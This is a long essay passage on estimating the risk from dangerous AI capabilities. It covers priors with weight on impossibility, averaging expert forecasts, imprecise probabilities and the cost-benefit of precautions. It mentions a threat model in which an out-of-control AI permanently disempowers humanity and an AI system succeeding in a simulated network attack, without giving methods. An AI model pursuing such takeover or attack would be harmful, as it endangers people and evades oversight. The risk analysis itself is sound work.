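| Expert | Attainable | Exists by 2030, if attainable | Catastrophe by 2030, if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 6% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 60% | 5% |

Expert A mostly doubts that the capability is possible, B expects it to come later, and C expects people to prevent a disaster. Evidence that the capability is attainable should greatly increase A's estimate and leave the other two unchanged.

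One way to separate the harm a capability could do from the chance that it arrives is to ask what would happen if it existed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, in each of several hypothetical scenarios.

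Questions about attainability may be rare because no event can confirm the answer "impossible", so nobody can score the answers properly. Asking whether most panelists will agree by 2100 avoids this problem, but it is a different question from whether the capability is attainable.

### A question that separates attainability, date and harm

A better survey would begin by describing a capability precisely enough to test, such as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. It would then ask:

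1. What is the probability that it is possible to build an AI system that can do this, at any date and at any cost?
2. Suppose it is possible. What is the probability that such a system will exist by the end of 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100?
3. Suppose such a system exists by the end of 2040. What is the probability that its use will cause at least $100 billion in losses during the following ten years?

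The probabilities in question 2 need not reach 100%, because people may never build the system even if it is possible. Question 3 needs a companion question about the losses from such attacks if no AI system can carry them out, since human attackers also cause damage.

The survey should also ask directly for the overall probability that the system will exist by 2040. An expert who answers 60% to question 1 and 50% for 2040 in question 2 implies an overall probability of 30%. If the same expert gives 45% when asked directly, the survey can show them the conflict and let them revise whichever answer they trust least.

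Very small probabilities need a further check. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X". Anyone who answers 0% or 1% to question 1 should therefore be asked the same question again as "1 in how many?"

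## How the choice of prior changes a risk estimate

The chance that a capability will do serious harm by a given date is the product of three probabilities:

risk = P(attainable) × P(reached by then | attainable) × P(serious harm | reached)

The formula covers only harm that comes through this one capability, so a forecaster has to add other routes to the same harm separately. A record of failures can lower the probability that the capability is attainable and the probability that it will be attained if it is, but it is little evidence about the probability of harm once the capability exists. A prior that gives impossibility no weight fixes the first of these probabilities at 1, whatever the record shows.

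### One record, five forecasts

Take a hypothetical capability that has failed to appear in 64 yearly trials, the same record that AGI had at the end of 2020. Five forecasters who agree about everything except the prior would give it these chances of appearing:

| Prior | Next 16 trials | Next 100 | Next 1,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 61% | 94% | 100% |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 4.2% | 22% | 73% | 100% |
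| The same, with a 20% initial weight on impossibility | 3.2% | 17% | 56% | 77% |
| Log-uniform, lower limit 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Uniform, with a 20% initial weight on impossibility | 1.1% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 5.8% |

Each figure is the product of the first two factors. In the third row, the 64 failures raise the weight on impossibility from 20% to 23%, so P(attainable) is 0.767. If the capability is attainable, the chance of reaching it in the next m trials is m/(363 + m), which is 4.2% for 16 trials. Multiplying the two gives 3.2%.

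If the capability has a 10% chance of causing serious harm once it appears, the risk over the next 16 trials is 2.0% under the uniform prior and 0.11% under the uniform prior with 20% on impossibility. Over 1,000 trials, the risks are 9.4% and 0.54%. The larger risk is 17 times the smaller in both cases, although the two forecasters have seen the same failures and disagree only about whether to give impossibility a 20% prior probability.

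The harm factor deserves as much attention as the prior. If reasonable people put it anywhere from 1% to 50%, their risk estimates can differ by up to a factor of 50 even when they agree on the prior.

### The ceiling

Only the two priors that give some weight to impossibility produce forecasts that level off below 100%. Those forecasts can never exceed the current probability that the capability is attainable, which is 77% in one case and 5.8% in the other. A longer forecast period raises the probability of reaching the capability, if it is attainable, towards 1, but doesn't change the probability that it is attainable.

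The weight reduces the forecast by the same proportion at every horizon. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that proportion is 23%. Over 16 trials, the reduction is one percentage point, which would be hard to notice among the other uncertainties, but over 1,000 trials it is 17 points.

As with AGI, the near-term effect nearly disappears if the forecaster raises the first-trial probability to keep the same 25% chance of success in the first 100 trials, but the long-term effect remains. Without the weight, the forecast is 22% for the next 100 trials and 73% for the next 1,000. With it, the forecast is 20% and 59%. Someone planning for the next decade or two could ignore the difference, but it matters for decisions with much longer horizons, such as where to bury nuclear waste.

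With an optimistic prior, the weight takes over at once. Even a small weight is enough, because 64 straight failures were so unlikely under the uniform prior:

| Initial weight on impossibility | Next 16 trials, uniform spread | Next 16 trials, first-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 12% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Assigning a 1% probability to the capability being impossible cuts the uniform prior's forecast from 20% to 12%. By the time that probability reaches 20%, the forecaster who expected quick success now gives the lower of the two estimates. Anyone who quotes the uniform prior's 20% forecast is therefore assuming that the capability is certain, or almost certain, to be possible.

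Over the next 16 trials, the log-uniform prior gives almost the same forecast as the uniform prior with a weight on impossibility (1.2% against 1.1%). But the log-uniform prior has no ceiling, and its forecast passes the other prior's 5.8% ceiling after about 120 further trials. It then climbs very slowly, taking about 600,000 trials to reach 50%. If a trial is a year, a forecaster could in practice treat this prior as having a low ceiling.

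Under all five priors, each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial. A different prior can have the opposite effect, as when someone searching a room for lost keys becomes more likely to find them in the next place they look. Davidson also considered a forecaster who thinks AGI will probably need somewhere between the computation that would run a human brain for two weeks and the computation that evolution used, about 20 orders of magnitude more. The forecaster spreads 80% of the probability evenly over that range, or 4% for each order of magnitude, and keeps 20% for AGI needing more than evolution used. By 2020, developers had passed through 2.7 orders of magnitude without success. That left 89% of the original probability, so the chance for the next order of magnitude rose from 4% to about 4.5%. This prior gave a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on how much developers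 spent.

The 20% is still an upper limit, because a search of the whole range may find nothing. But the forecaster needs a reason to accept the range, and nobody has proposed one for a capability like designing self-replicating machinery.

### Several capabilities and one obstacle

Risk estimates often cover several dangerous capabilities at once. Suppose there are three, each with a 50% chance of being attainable. If they are independent, the chance that all three are impossible is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one is attainable is 87.5%. But they may all depend on the same thing, such as an ability to plan reliably over many months. If either all three are attainable or none is, the chance that at least one is attainable is only 50%.

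A case in between is more realistic. Suppose a shared obstacle has a 25% chance of blocking all three capabilities. If it doesn't, each is attainable with probability 2/3, independently of the others. Each capability still has a 50% chance of being attainable overall.

| Relation between the three | At least one attainable | All three attainable | Expected number attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
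| Partly shared obstacle | 72% | 22% | 1.5 |
| Stand or fall together | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |

A shared obstacle can raise or lower the risk, depending on how the harm would happen. If any one of the capabilities could cause a catastrophe, the shared obstacle lowers the risk. If an attacker would need all three, it raises the risk, because the capabilities are more likely to arrive together. If each capability does separate damage, the expected damage is the same in every row.

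A possible shared obstacle also affects how much a result about one capability should change the estimates for the others. In the middle row, seeing one of the capabilities rules out the obstacle and raises the other two from 50% to 67%, while proof that one is impossible lowers the others to 33%. Neither discovery should change the other estimates if the three are independent, but either one determines the other two if all three must be attainable or all impossible. A forecaster who gives three separate estimates without saying how they are related leaves out what people need to update the remaining estimates after the first result.

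Davidson also modeled AGI as requiring several breakthroughs. He gave each breakthrough its own prior and assumed that they were independent, then adjusted the priors to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same as in his simpler model. With this adjustment, requiring more breakthroughs raised the forecast. The simpler model, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance was 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with 100.

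A long list of required breakthroughs moves the fixed 100-year probability into later years, because nobody completes such a list in the first few. The model made no assumption about how many breakthroughs researchers had already achieved by 2020, so it allowed for the possibility that only one was missing. A forecaster who is confident that several are still missing should give a lower estimate.

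Davidson called the independence assumption fairly unrealistic. It implies that solving several problems quickly gives no reason to expect the next one to be easy, and few people reason about AI that way after the past few years. But he thought it was enough for two of the requirements to be roughly independent.

### An empty galaxy

Multiplying uncertain factors raises a further problem, which astronomers met before AI forecasters did. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Using a best guess for each factor often gives an answer in the hundreds or more, which makes the lack of any sign puzzling.

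Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each uncertain factor. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the simulations.

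The expected number of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The uncertainty only changes how the possibilities are distributed around that average, so that some possible galaxies hold thousands of civilisations and many hold none.

Their serious estimate shows the same thing on a larger scale. The mean number of detectable civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking into account that we have observed no other civilisations.

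Most of the uncertainty came from the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so raising the median by ten orders of magnitude made little difference. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, they found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Such a long tail of tiny values has much the same effect as assigning some probability to impossibility, although no value in it is exactly zero. The log-uniform prior gives low forecasts because it has the same kind of tail.

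### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He adapted a six-step path to disaster from Joseph Carlsmith's report on the subject, so that it began with the invention of AGI and ended with an out-of-control system permanently disempowering humanity. He then asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

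Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by choosing a respondent at random for each step and using that person's answer. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. He summarised them by converting each probability to odds and taking the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), which gave 1.6%.

The results bunch at the low end because, when probabilities are multiplied, a high answer at one step can't offset a low answer at another. If one step has a probability of 10%, the whole path has a probability of at most 10%, since no other step can exceed 100%. Bates is right about this and that people easily overlook it when they multiply in their heads.

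The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's contest for challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Commenters on the announcement raised two objections to the essay, both relevant to attainability.

Ted Sanders objected that a number of civilisations and a probability are different kinds of quantity. A galaxy can have a high expected number of civilisations and still have a high chance of containing none, so it makes sense to consider more than the mean. But a probability of a probability is just a probability. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to a risk of 2% and a 50% chance to a risk of 30% should expect a catastrophe with probability 16%, and the spread between the two risks doesn't change that. Sanders softened his criticism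 after rereading, when he saw that Bates was combining the views of different people. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Schukraft's announcement, said that the headline figure should have been the ordinary average of the artificial forecasts, which is 9.7%, six times the published figure.

Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds, arguing that it has the best record for combining forecasts of complicated events. He added that the ordinary average gives too much influence to a single alarmed expert, because the average of ten estimates can't fall below a tenth of the highest one. He thought the real mistake was assuming that a respondent's answers at different steps are independent.

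In a small example, one respondent gives 90% for each of two steps, and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying each person's answers gives forecasts of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random adds two forecasts of 9%, which lowers the average to 25%. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, random mixing lowers the average because it combines some of their high answers with other people's low ones. Sevilla would have multiplied each person's six answers first and then combined the resulting forecasts.

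Bates called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and thought a better statistician could fix it. Sandberg and colleagues had faced the same worry about their own factors. They tested two ways the factors might be linked, including life spreading from planet to planet, and found only a modest effect. The effect may not be as modest for opinions about AI.

### Which average a decision needs

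The geometric mean of odds is a sensible way to guess what the evidence supports when several people have seen much the same evidence and each gives a noisy estimate based on it. But when the uncertainty concerns a fact about the world, such as whether a capability is attainable, only the arithmetic mean gives the right expected loss.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories, half with a 1% chance of burning down and half with a 50% chance, and cannot tell which are which. About 255 will burn. If the insurer set its prices using the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a 9.1% risk for each factory, it would collect only enough to pay for 91 fires.

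The geometric mean fails when a prior puts any weight on impossibility, because a single zero makes the result zero. Adamczewski ran into the same problem with survey answers. If a capability has a 50% chance of being impossible and, if it is attainable, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 10%, but the geometric mean is zero. It would still be zero if the chance of impossibility were 1%. Bates avoided this by changing every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%, which is reasonable for respondents who were speaking loosely. A forecaster who thinks the capability may really be impossible cannot make the same change.

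His 9.7% is therefore the better figure for calculating expected losses, but it still has the problem of independence. Its reliability also depends on how well the views of 42 self-selected respondents reflect the evidence about AI.

The arithmetic mean is also right for a forecaster who cannot choose between priors, but the weights have to be updated on the evidence. Davidson gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. With fixed weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 9.5%. When he updated the weights on the failures up to 2020, the weight on the 1/10 prior fell from a third to 7%, and the forecast fell to 5.4%.

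The same method applies to the five priors in the first table. The weighted average of their forecasts is 2.9% for the next 16 trials, 14% for the next 100 and 46% for the next 1,000. A simple average for the next 16 trials would be 5.9%. The uniform prior gave 64 failures a very low probability, so its weight drops from 20% to 0.6% and its high forecast barely affects the weighted average.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

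Suppose the harm would cost $1 trillion, and a precaution would halve the chance of it over the next 16 years. As before, the chance of harm if the capability appears is 10%.

| Prior | Risk of harm in 16 years | Expected loss | Expected saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.0% | $19.8 billion | $9.9 billion |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 0.42% | $4.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
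| The same, with a 20% initial weight on impossibility | 0.32% | $3.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Log-uniform, lower limit 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.12% | $1.2 billion | $610 million |
| Uniform, with a 20% initial weight on impossibility | 0.11% | $1.1 billion | $570 million |

The choice among the five priors affects whether a precaution is worth buying only when it costs between $570 million and $9.9 billion. A $300 million precaution is worth buying under all five priors, and a $15 billion one is worth buying under none. At $1 billion, the first three forecasters would pay and the last two would not. Someone who started with equal weight on all five priors would expect to save $1.4 billion, and would pay.

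If the harm were ten times as large, the disputed range would also move up tenfold, and the $1 billion precaution would be worth its cost under every prior. The same would be true if one payment of $1 billion bought a century of protection, since the expected saving would be at least $1.8 billion under every prior. This second result assumes that the buyer counts losses in the distant future as heavily as losses now, which few governments do.

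Bates makes a similar point about his own result. He thinks so many cheap and useful safety measures still need funding that it hardly matters for now whether the risk is 1% or 10%. That is probably true of the cheapest measures, but the argument doesn't help decide whether to take an expensive one, such as delaying a valuable technology for years.

Some people prefer a fixed probability threshold to a calculation of costs. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of a technology that humanity might not survive appearing within a decade justifies urgent research and precautions. For the hypothetical capability, the chance of its appearing in the next ten years is 13% under the uniform prior, 2.7% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 2.1% when that prior also puts some weight on the capability being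 impossible. Under the other two priors it is just under 0.8%. Three forecasters would therefore act and two would not, although 0.8% is so close to the threshold that treating it as safe would be odd. A threshold is useful for deciding which risks deserve a closer look, but it ignores what the precaution costs.

Research into whether the capability is attainable can also be valuable before deciding on the precaution. Bates argues that much more money should go into learning whether the risk from AI is high or low, since the answer might save trillions of dollars in unnecessary protection. But a sceptic can gain the most from such research. The forecaster in the last row is 94% sure that the capability is impossible and declines to pay $1 billion for the precaution. If research showed that the capability was attainable, this forecaster would expect it soon, and the precaution would be worth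 $9.9 billion, or $8.9 billion after its cost. A 5.8% chance of that gain is worth about $515 million. The forecaster in the third row is only 23% sure that the capability is impossible and would buy the precaution without the research. For this forecaster, the research is worth about $230 million because it might show that the $1 billion was unnecessary.

Both values assume that the research answers the question with certainty. An argument that might be flawed is worth less, as is a laboratory test that could fail for reasons unrelated to whether the capability is attainable.

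## Whether to give a range instead of a single probability

After the same 64 failures, the five priors gave chances from 1.1% to 20% that the capability would appear in the next 16 trials. A weighted average combines these into one figure, but some statisticians and philosophers think a forecaster with no grounds for choosing among the priors should keep them all and report a range.

Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, uses two urns to explain the motive for giving a range. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and the other holds black and white marbles in unknown proportions. Many people would give a 50% chance of drawing black from either, although they know much more about the first urn. Likewise, if a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a capability nobody understands is attainable, the number doesn't show how little the forecaster knows.

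The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of priors to a committee. Each member holds one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the forecaster is sure only of what all the members agree on. If the forecaster knows nothing, the members may agree on very little. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) recounts a proof by the statistician Peter Walley that the only coherent model meeting two principles of ignorance gives every uncertain event a probability range from 0 to 1.

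### Walley's model

Walley wanted a set of priors that expresses almost this much ignorance at the start but still allows learning from the data. His example, quoted in Bernard's *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006), is a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and asks how likely red is on a future draw.

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley considers drawing from a bag when nobody knows which colours are in it. He therefore requires that the probability of drawing a given colour not depend on how people list the possible colours. The uniform prior fails this requirement. Before the first draw, it gives red a 50% chance if the list is "red" and "not red", but 25% if the list is "red", "blue", "green" and "other". Similarly, it would give an AI system a 50% chance of passing its first test if the possible results were "pass" and "fail",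 but 25% if the testers distinguished three kinds of failure.

Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, fixes the total number of virtual results, s, but not how many of them are successes. With only two outcomes, the priors in the set are beta distributions with st virtual successes and s(1 − t) virtual failures, where t takes every value between 0 and 1. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

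st / (n + s)

which covers every value between 0 and s/(n + s). With s = 2 and 64 failures, the range runs from 0 to 2/66, or 3%. One red marble in six draws gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8.

The value of s is the number of failures needed to lower the upper end of the range from its initial 100% to 50%. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). With two outcomes, the set of priors for s = 1 includes the Jeffreys prior, and the set for s = 2 includes the uniform prior.

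Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, found that with s = 2 the upper estimate falls too fast when something has never happened. They considered a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded breakdowns, none of which had disabled three components at once. An expert had estimated that at most 1.5% of breakdowns would do this, and with s = 2 that upper estimate fell to under 0.1% after the 36 breakdowns were taken into account. They thought an engineer might reasonably want to see ten contrary cases before halving the upper estimate, and recommended letting s range from 1 to 10.

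| s | Next trial, after 64 failures | Next 16 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.5% | 0 to 20% |
| 2 | 0 to 3.0% | 0 to 36% |
| 10 | 0 to 14% | 0 to 88% |

The upper ends of the ranges come from priors with almost no virtual failures, which gave success on the first trial a probability close to 1. Few people would have held such a view about a disputed capability, so the upper ends are not serious forecasts.

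The model also doesn't help estimate whether the capability is attainable. As long as t lies strictly between 0 and 1, every prior in the set is a proper beta distribution and so assigns probability 1 to eventual success.

### Sets that cannot learn

Leaving attainability open requires priors that put some weight on impossibility. A forecaster who has no reason to prefer one weight to another might include every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose each prior spreads the rest of its probability uniformly, so that 64 failures multiply the odds of impossibility by 65:

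| Weight on impossibility before the failures | After 64 failures |
|---|---|
| 0.016% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 99% |

Every member of the committee now gives more weight to impossibility, but the range is still 0 to 100%. For any weight in between, some member started with a lower weight that the failures raised to it. The same would be true after a million failures.

Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley was not troubled by it because he regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state and did not expect a model of it to be useful. His model avoids the problem when predicting the next trial because a single failure rules out θ = 1, so the upper end of the range can fall.

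That solution depends on accurate tests. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves that when people observe a quantity only indirectly, a range of predictions that starts as wide as possible can stay that wide whatever data they collect. For example, if a scoring program sometimes records a success as a failure, a recorded failure no longer rules out θ = 1, so the upper end of Walley's range stays at 100%.

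Vallinder argues that inertia is much more common than its defenders suppose. If the evidence alone decides which priors belong in the set, weak evidence excludes very few, and the range for almost every belief stays the same as new evidence comes in. A forecaster can avoid this only by leaving out priors that the evidence permits, which makes the choice of set largely subjective and removes much of the advantage over choosing a single prior.

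Evidence does shift a narrower set of priors. If the weights on the capability being unattainable run from 5% to 50%, 64 failures raise the range to 77–98% under the uniform spread. With a first-trial success probability of 1/300, the same failures raise it only to 6–55%, which is slightly wider than before. The forecaster still has to justify choosing 5% and 50% as the endpoints.

Another proposal is to discard priors that made the evidence very improbable. If the forecaster drops every prior that gave the 64 failures less than a tenth of the probability they would have if success were impossible, the range under the uniform spread becomes 86% to 100%. But this procedure can remove optimistic priors and never sceptical ones, which biases it, because failures are never surprising to someone who thinks success is impossible.

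### Choosing a precaution with a range

Suppose, as before, that the capability has a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm if it appears within 16 years, and that a precaution would halve the risk. Under Walley's model with s = 2, the expected loss without the precaution is between zero and $36 billion, so the expected saving is between zero and $18 billion. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several rules for such cases. For a precaution that costs $1 billion, they give different answers:

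| Rule | How it works | Buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Choose the option with the best worst-case expectation | Yes |
| Γ-maximax | Choose the option with the best best-case expectation | No |
| Interval dominance | Reject an option if its best case is worse than another's worst case | Either |
| Maximality | Reject an option if some other option is better under every prior | Either |
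| E-admissibility | Keep an option only if it is best under at least one prior | Either |

Γ-maximin is the cautious choice, but in this example it means using the most alarming prior in the set. A forecaster using it would pay up to $10 billion with s = 1, $18 billion with s = 2 and $44 billion with s = 10, and no observation of AI can show which s is right. Γ-maximin also doesn't clearly support taking a precaution that might itself do great harm, for instance by delaying a medical technology.

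The last three rules have the opposite weakness. Because Walley's range starts at zero, they would allow a government to refuse a one-dollar precaution.

These decision rules are more useful with a set that excludes zero, such as the five priors. A $300 million precaution is worth its cost under all five, so maximality and E-admissibility both require it. Interval dominance still permits refusal because the ranges of expected total cost overlap: $0.9 billion to $10.2 billion with the precaution and $1.1 billion to $19.8 billion without it. The overlap is a poor reason to refuse, since it comes from comparing the cost with the precaution under one prior to the cost without it under another.

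Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different options when one option is a compromise between the others. Suppose a half-measure costs $600 million and removes a quarter of the risk. Doing nothing is cheapest if the expected loss is below $2 billion, and the full $1 billion precaution is cheapest above that. E-admissibility therefore excludes the half-measure, because it is never the best option. Maximality permits it, because neither alternative beats it under every prior.

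The philosopher Adam Elga objected that people who use such sets can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet loses $10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and wins $15 otherwise, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But if the chance of heads could be anything, a permissive rule lets someone refuse the first bet and then the second. Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga had not established his case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Elga has since acknowledged that one kind of rule does forbid refusing both. But that rule has odd results in other problems. A government can avoid the problem Elga describes by considering related precautions together.

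### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

A range still suggests that the estimate rests on some measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they reject three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI. Past events don't help because none is similar enough, and neither does theory, because nobody has a model of AI comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

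Forecasters' records also can't show whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, and the second does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from the usual logarithmic score that the first is better. This assumes the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, much of the noise cancels and roughly 100,000 would be enough, but nobody has a record that long either.

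Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks even a range is more than anyone can justify. He examines a model in which humanity survives if any of four safeguards works, the first being that scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones fail, the chance of doom is 6.25%. Adding "something we haven't thought of" as a fifth safeguard, also at 50%, halves this to 3.1%. If that "something" is four separate safeguards at 50% each, the chance is 0.39%. Grossi concludes that the most anyone can give is a figure conditional on assumptions about the unknown safeguards.

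Grossi's last step doesn't necessarily follow, though. When the unknown is split into four, the chance that something unforeseen will save humanity rises from 50% to 94%, but a forecaster could instead keep the total at 50% and divide it among the four. Grossi is still right that no data determine the 50%.

These criticisms are weaker against attainability estimates for some capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think people can usefully forecast AI milestones if the definitions are clear and relevant to the real world. A precisely defined network attack has a record of tests, so forecasters can compare their estimates with results. Self-replicating machinery has hardly any record and its theory is disputed, so it is much closer to the case the criticisms describe.

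### Whether evidence can settle the number

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay published on LessWrong in 2026, argues that the problem remains even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose one theory predicts that AI will eventually destroy humanity and another predicts that it won't. The first theory also predicts safe years before the catastrophe, so another safe year is about equally likely under both theories and barely changes the odds between them.

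Other evidence may even increase disagreement. If a new model discovers many security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that the warning will prompt governments to act.

For attainability, the first argument is only partly right. Under the uniform prior, the 64 failures multiply the odds of "impossible" by 65. Under a prior that gives the first trial a 1/300 chance of success, they multiply those odds by only 1.2, and it would take 299 failures to double them. Failures can therefore settle a dispute with someone who expected quick success, but they do little to settle one with someone who expected a long wait.

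A first success, like Mythos Preview's in the simulated network attack, immediately shows that the capability is attainable, whatever theory people hold. A catastrophe would show just as conclusively that catastrophe is possible, but too late for the evidence to be useful.

As an exception, according to the essay, rival theories can converge if their supporters agree in advance on an observable event that must precede the catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. For attainability, a genuine success in achieving the capability meets both conditions, because it can logically only raise estimates that the capability is attainable.

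A single probability that a capability is attainable isn't automatically enough for judging risk. Suppose two forecasters each give a 20% chance that a capability will appear and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, for a risk of 2%. The first thinks the 10% applies however the capability appears. The second thinks it is equally likely to appear first in a laboratory test or in a real attack. A laboratory test would allow time to prepare and leave a 1% risk of disaster, while a real attack would carry a 19% risk. If the capability then appears in a laboratory test, the first forecaster's risk estimate rises to 10% and the second's falls to 1%. Both now agree that the capability is attainable, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of ten.

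### Deciding without a reliable number

A common reply to the critics is that any decision implies a probability anyway. A government that rejects the $1 billion precaution because of its cost is acting as if the chance of the $1 trillion harm were below 0.2%, since halving a larger chance would save more than the precaution costs. If it also buys a $300 million precaution with the same effect, it is acting as if the chance were above 0.06%.

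But these choices reveal only limits on the probability, and a range of 0.06% to 0.2% explains them as well as any single figure does. The philosopher Mark Kaplan adds that a person who names 0.8 because someone demands a number gains no reason to believe it. The reply shows that governments can't avoid acting on some view of the risk and should do so consistently, but not that forecasters must publish one probability.

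A stronger reply is that low estimates are unreliable too. If the true chance of a disaster were 1%, someone who had put it at one in a million would still look right 99 times out of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting below their essay asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

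Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is partly political. They hold that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify the estimates behind the policy, so overestimates deserve more scrutiny. This is a reasonable standard for a ban on publishing AI models, but it is much less relevant to paying for more tests, which restricts nobody. They favour policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but the second requirement rules out any precaution that helps only if the danger is real. The reader suggests also requiring that policies help if the risk is high.

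Ranges are harder to score than single probabilities. A good scoring rule for single probabilities gives forecasters their best score, on average, when they state what they really believe. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no numerical score can do this in the same strict sense for ranges. A tournament therefore can't easily discourage people from giving overly wide ranges, such as 0 to 100%, which is never wrong.

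Readers can criticise a range more easily if they know the assumptions behind each end. For example, "between 1.1% and 20% over the next 16 trials" is more informative with a note that both figures treat all positive success rates as equally likely, and that the lower one also starts with a 20% chance that the capability is impossible. Someone who thinks the capability is probably very hard can then see that neither end represents their view.

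A forecaster can also treat the probability as an input and work out the best decision for each value. According to the LessWrong essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom did this in a paper that worked out the best time to build superintelligence for every chance of catastrophe from 1% to 99%. The decision about the $1 billion precaution changes only at a risk of 0.2%, so people who disagree about the exact risk need to agree only on whether it is above or below 0.2%.
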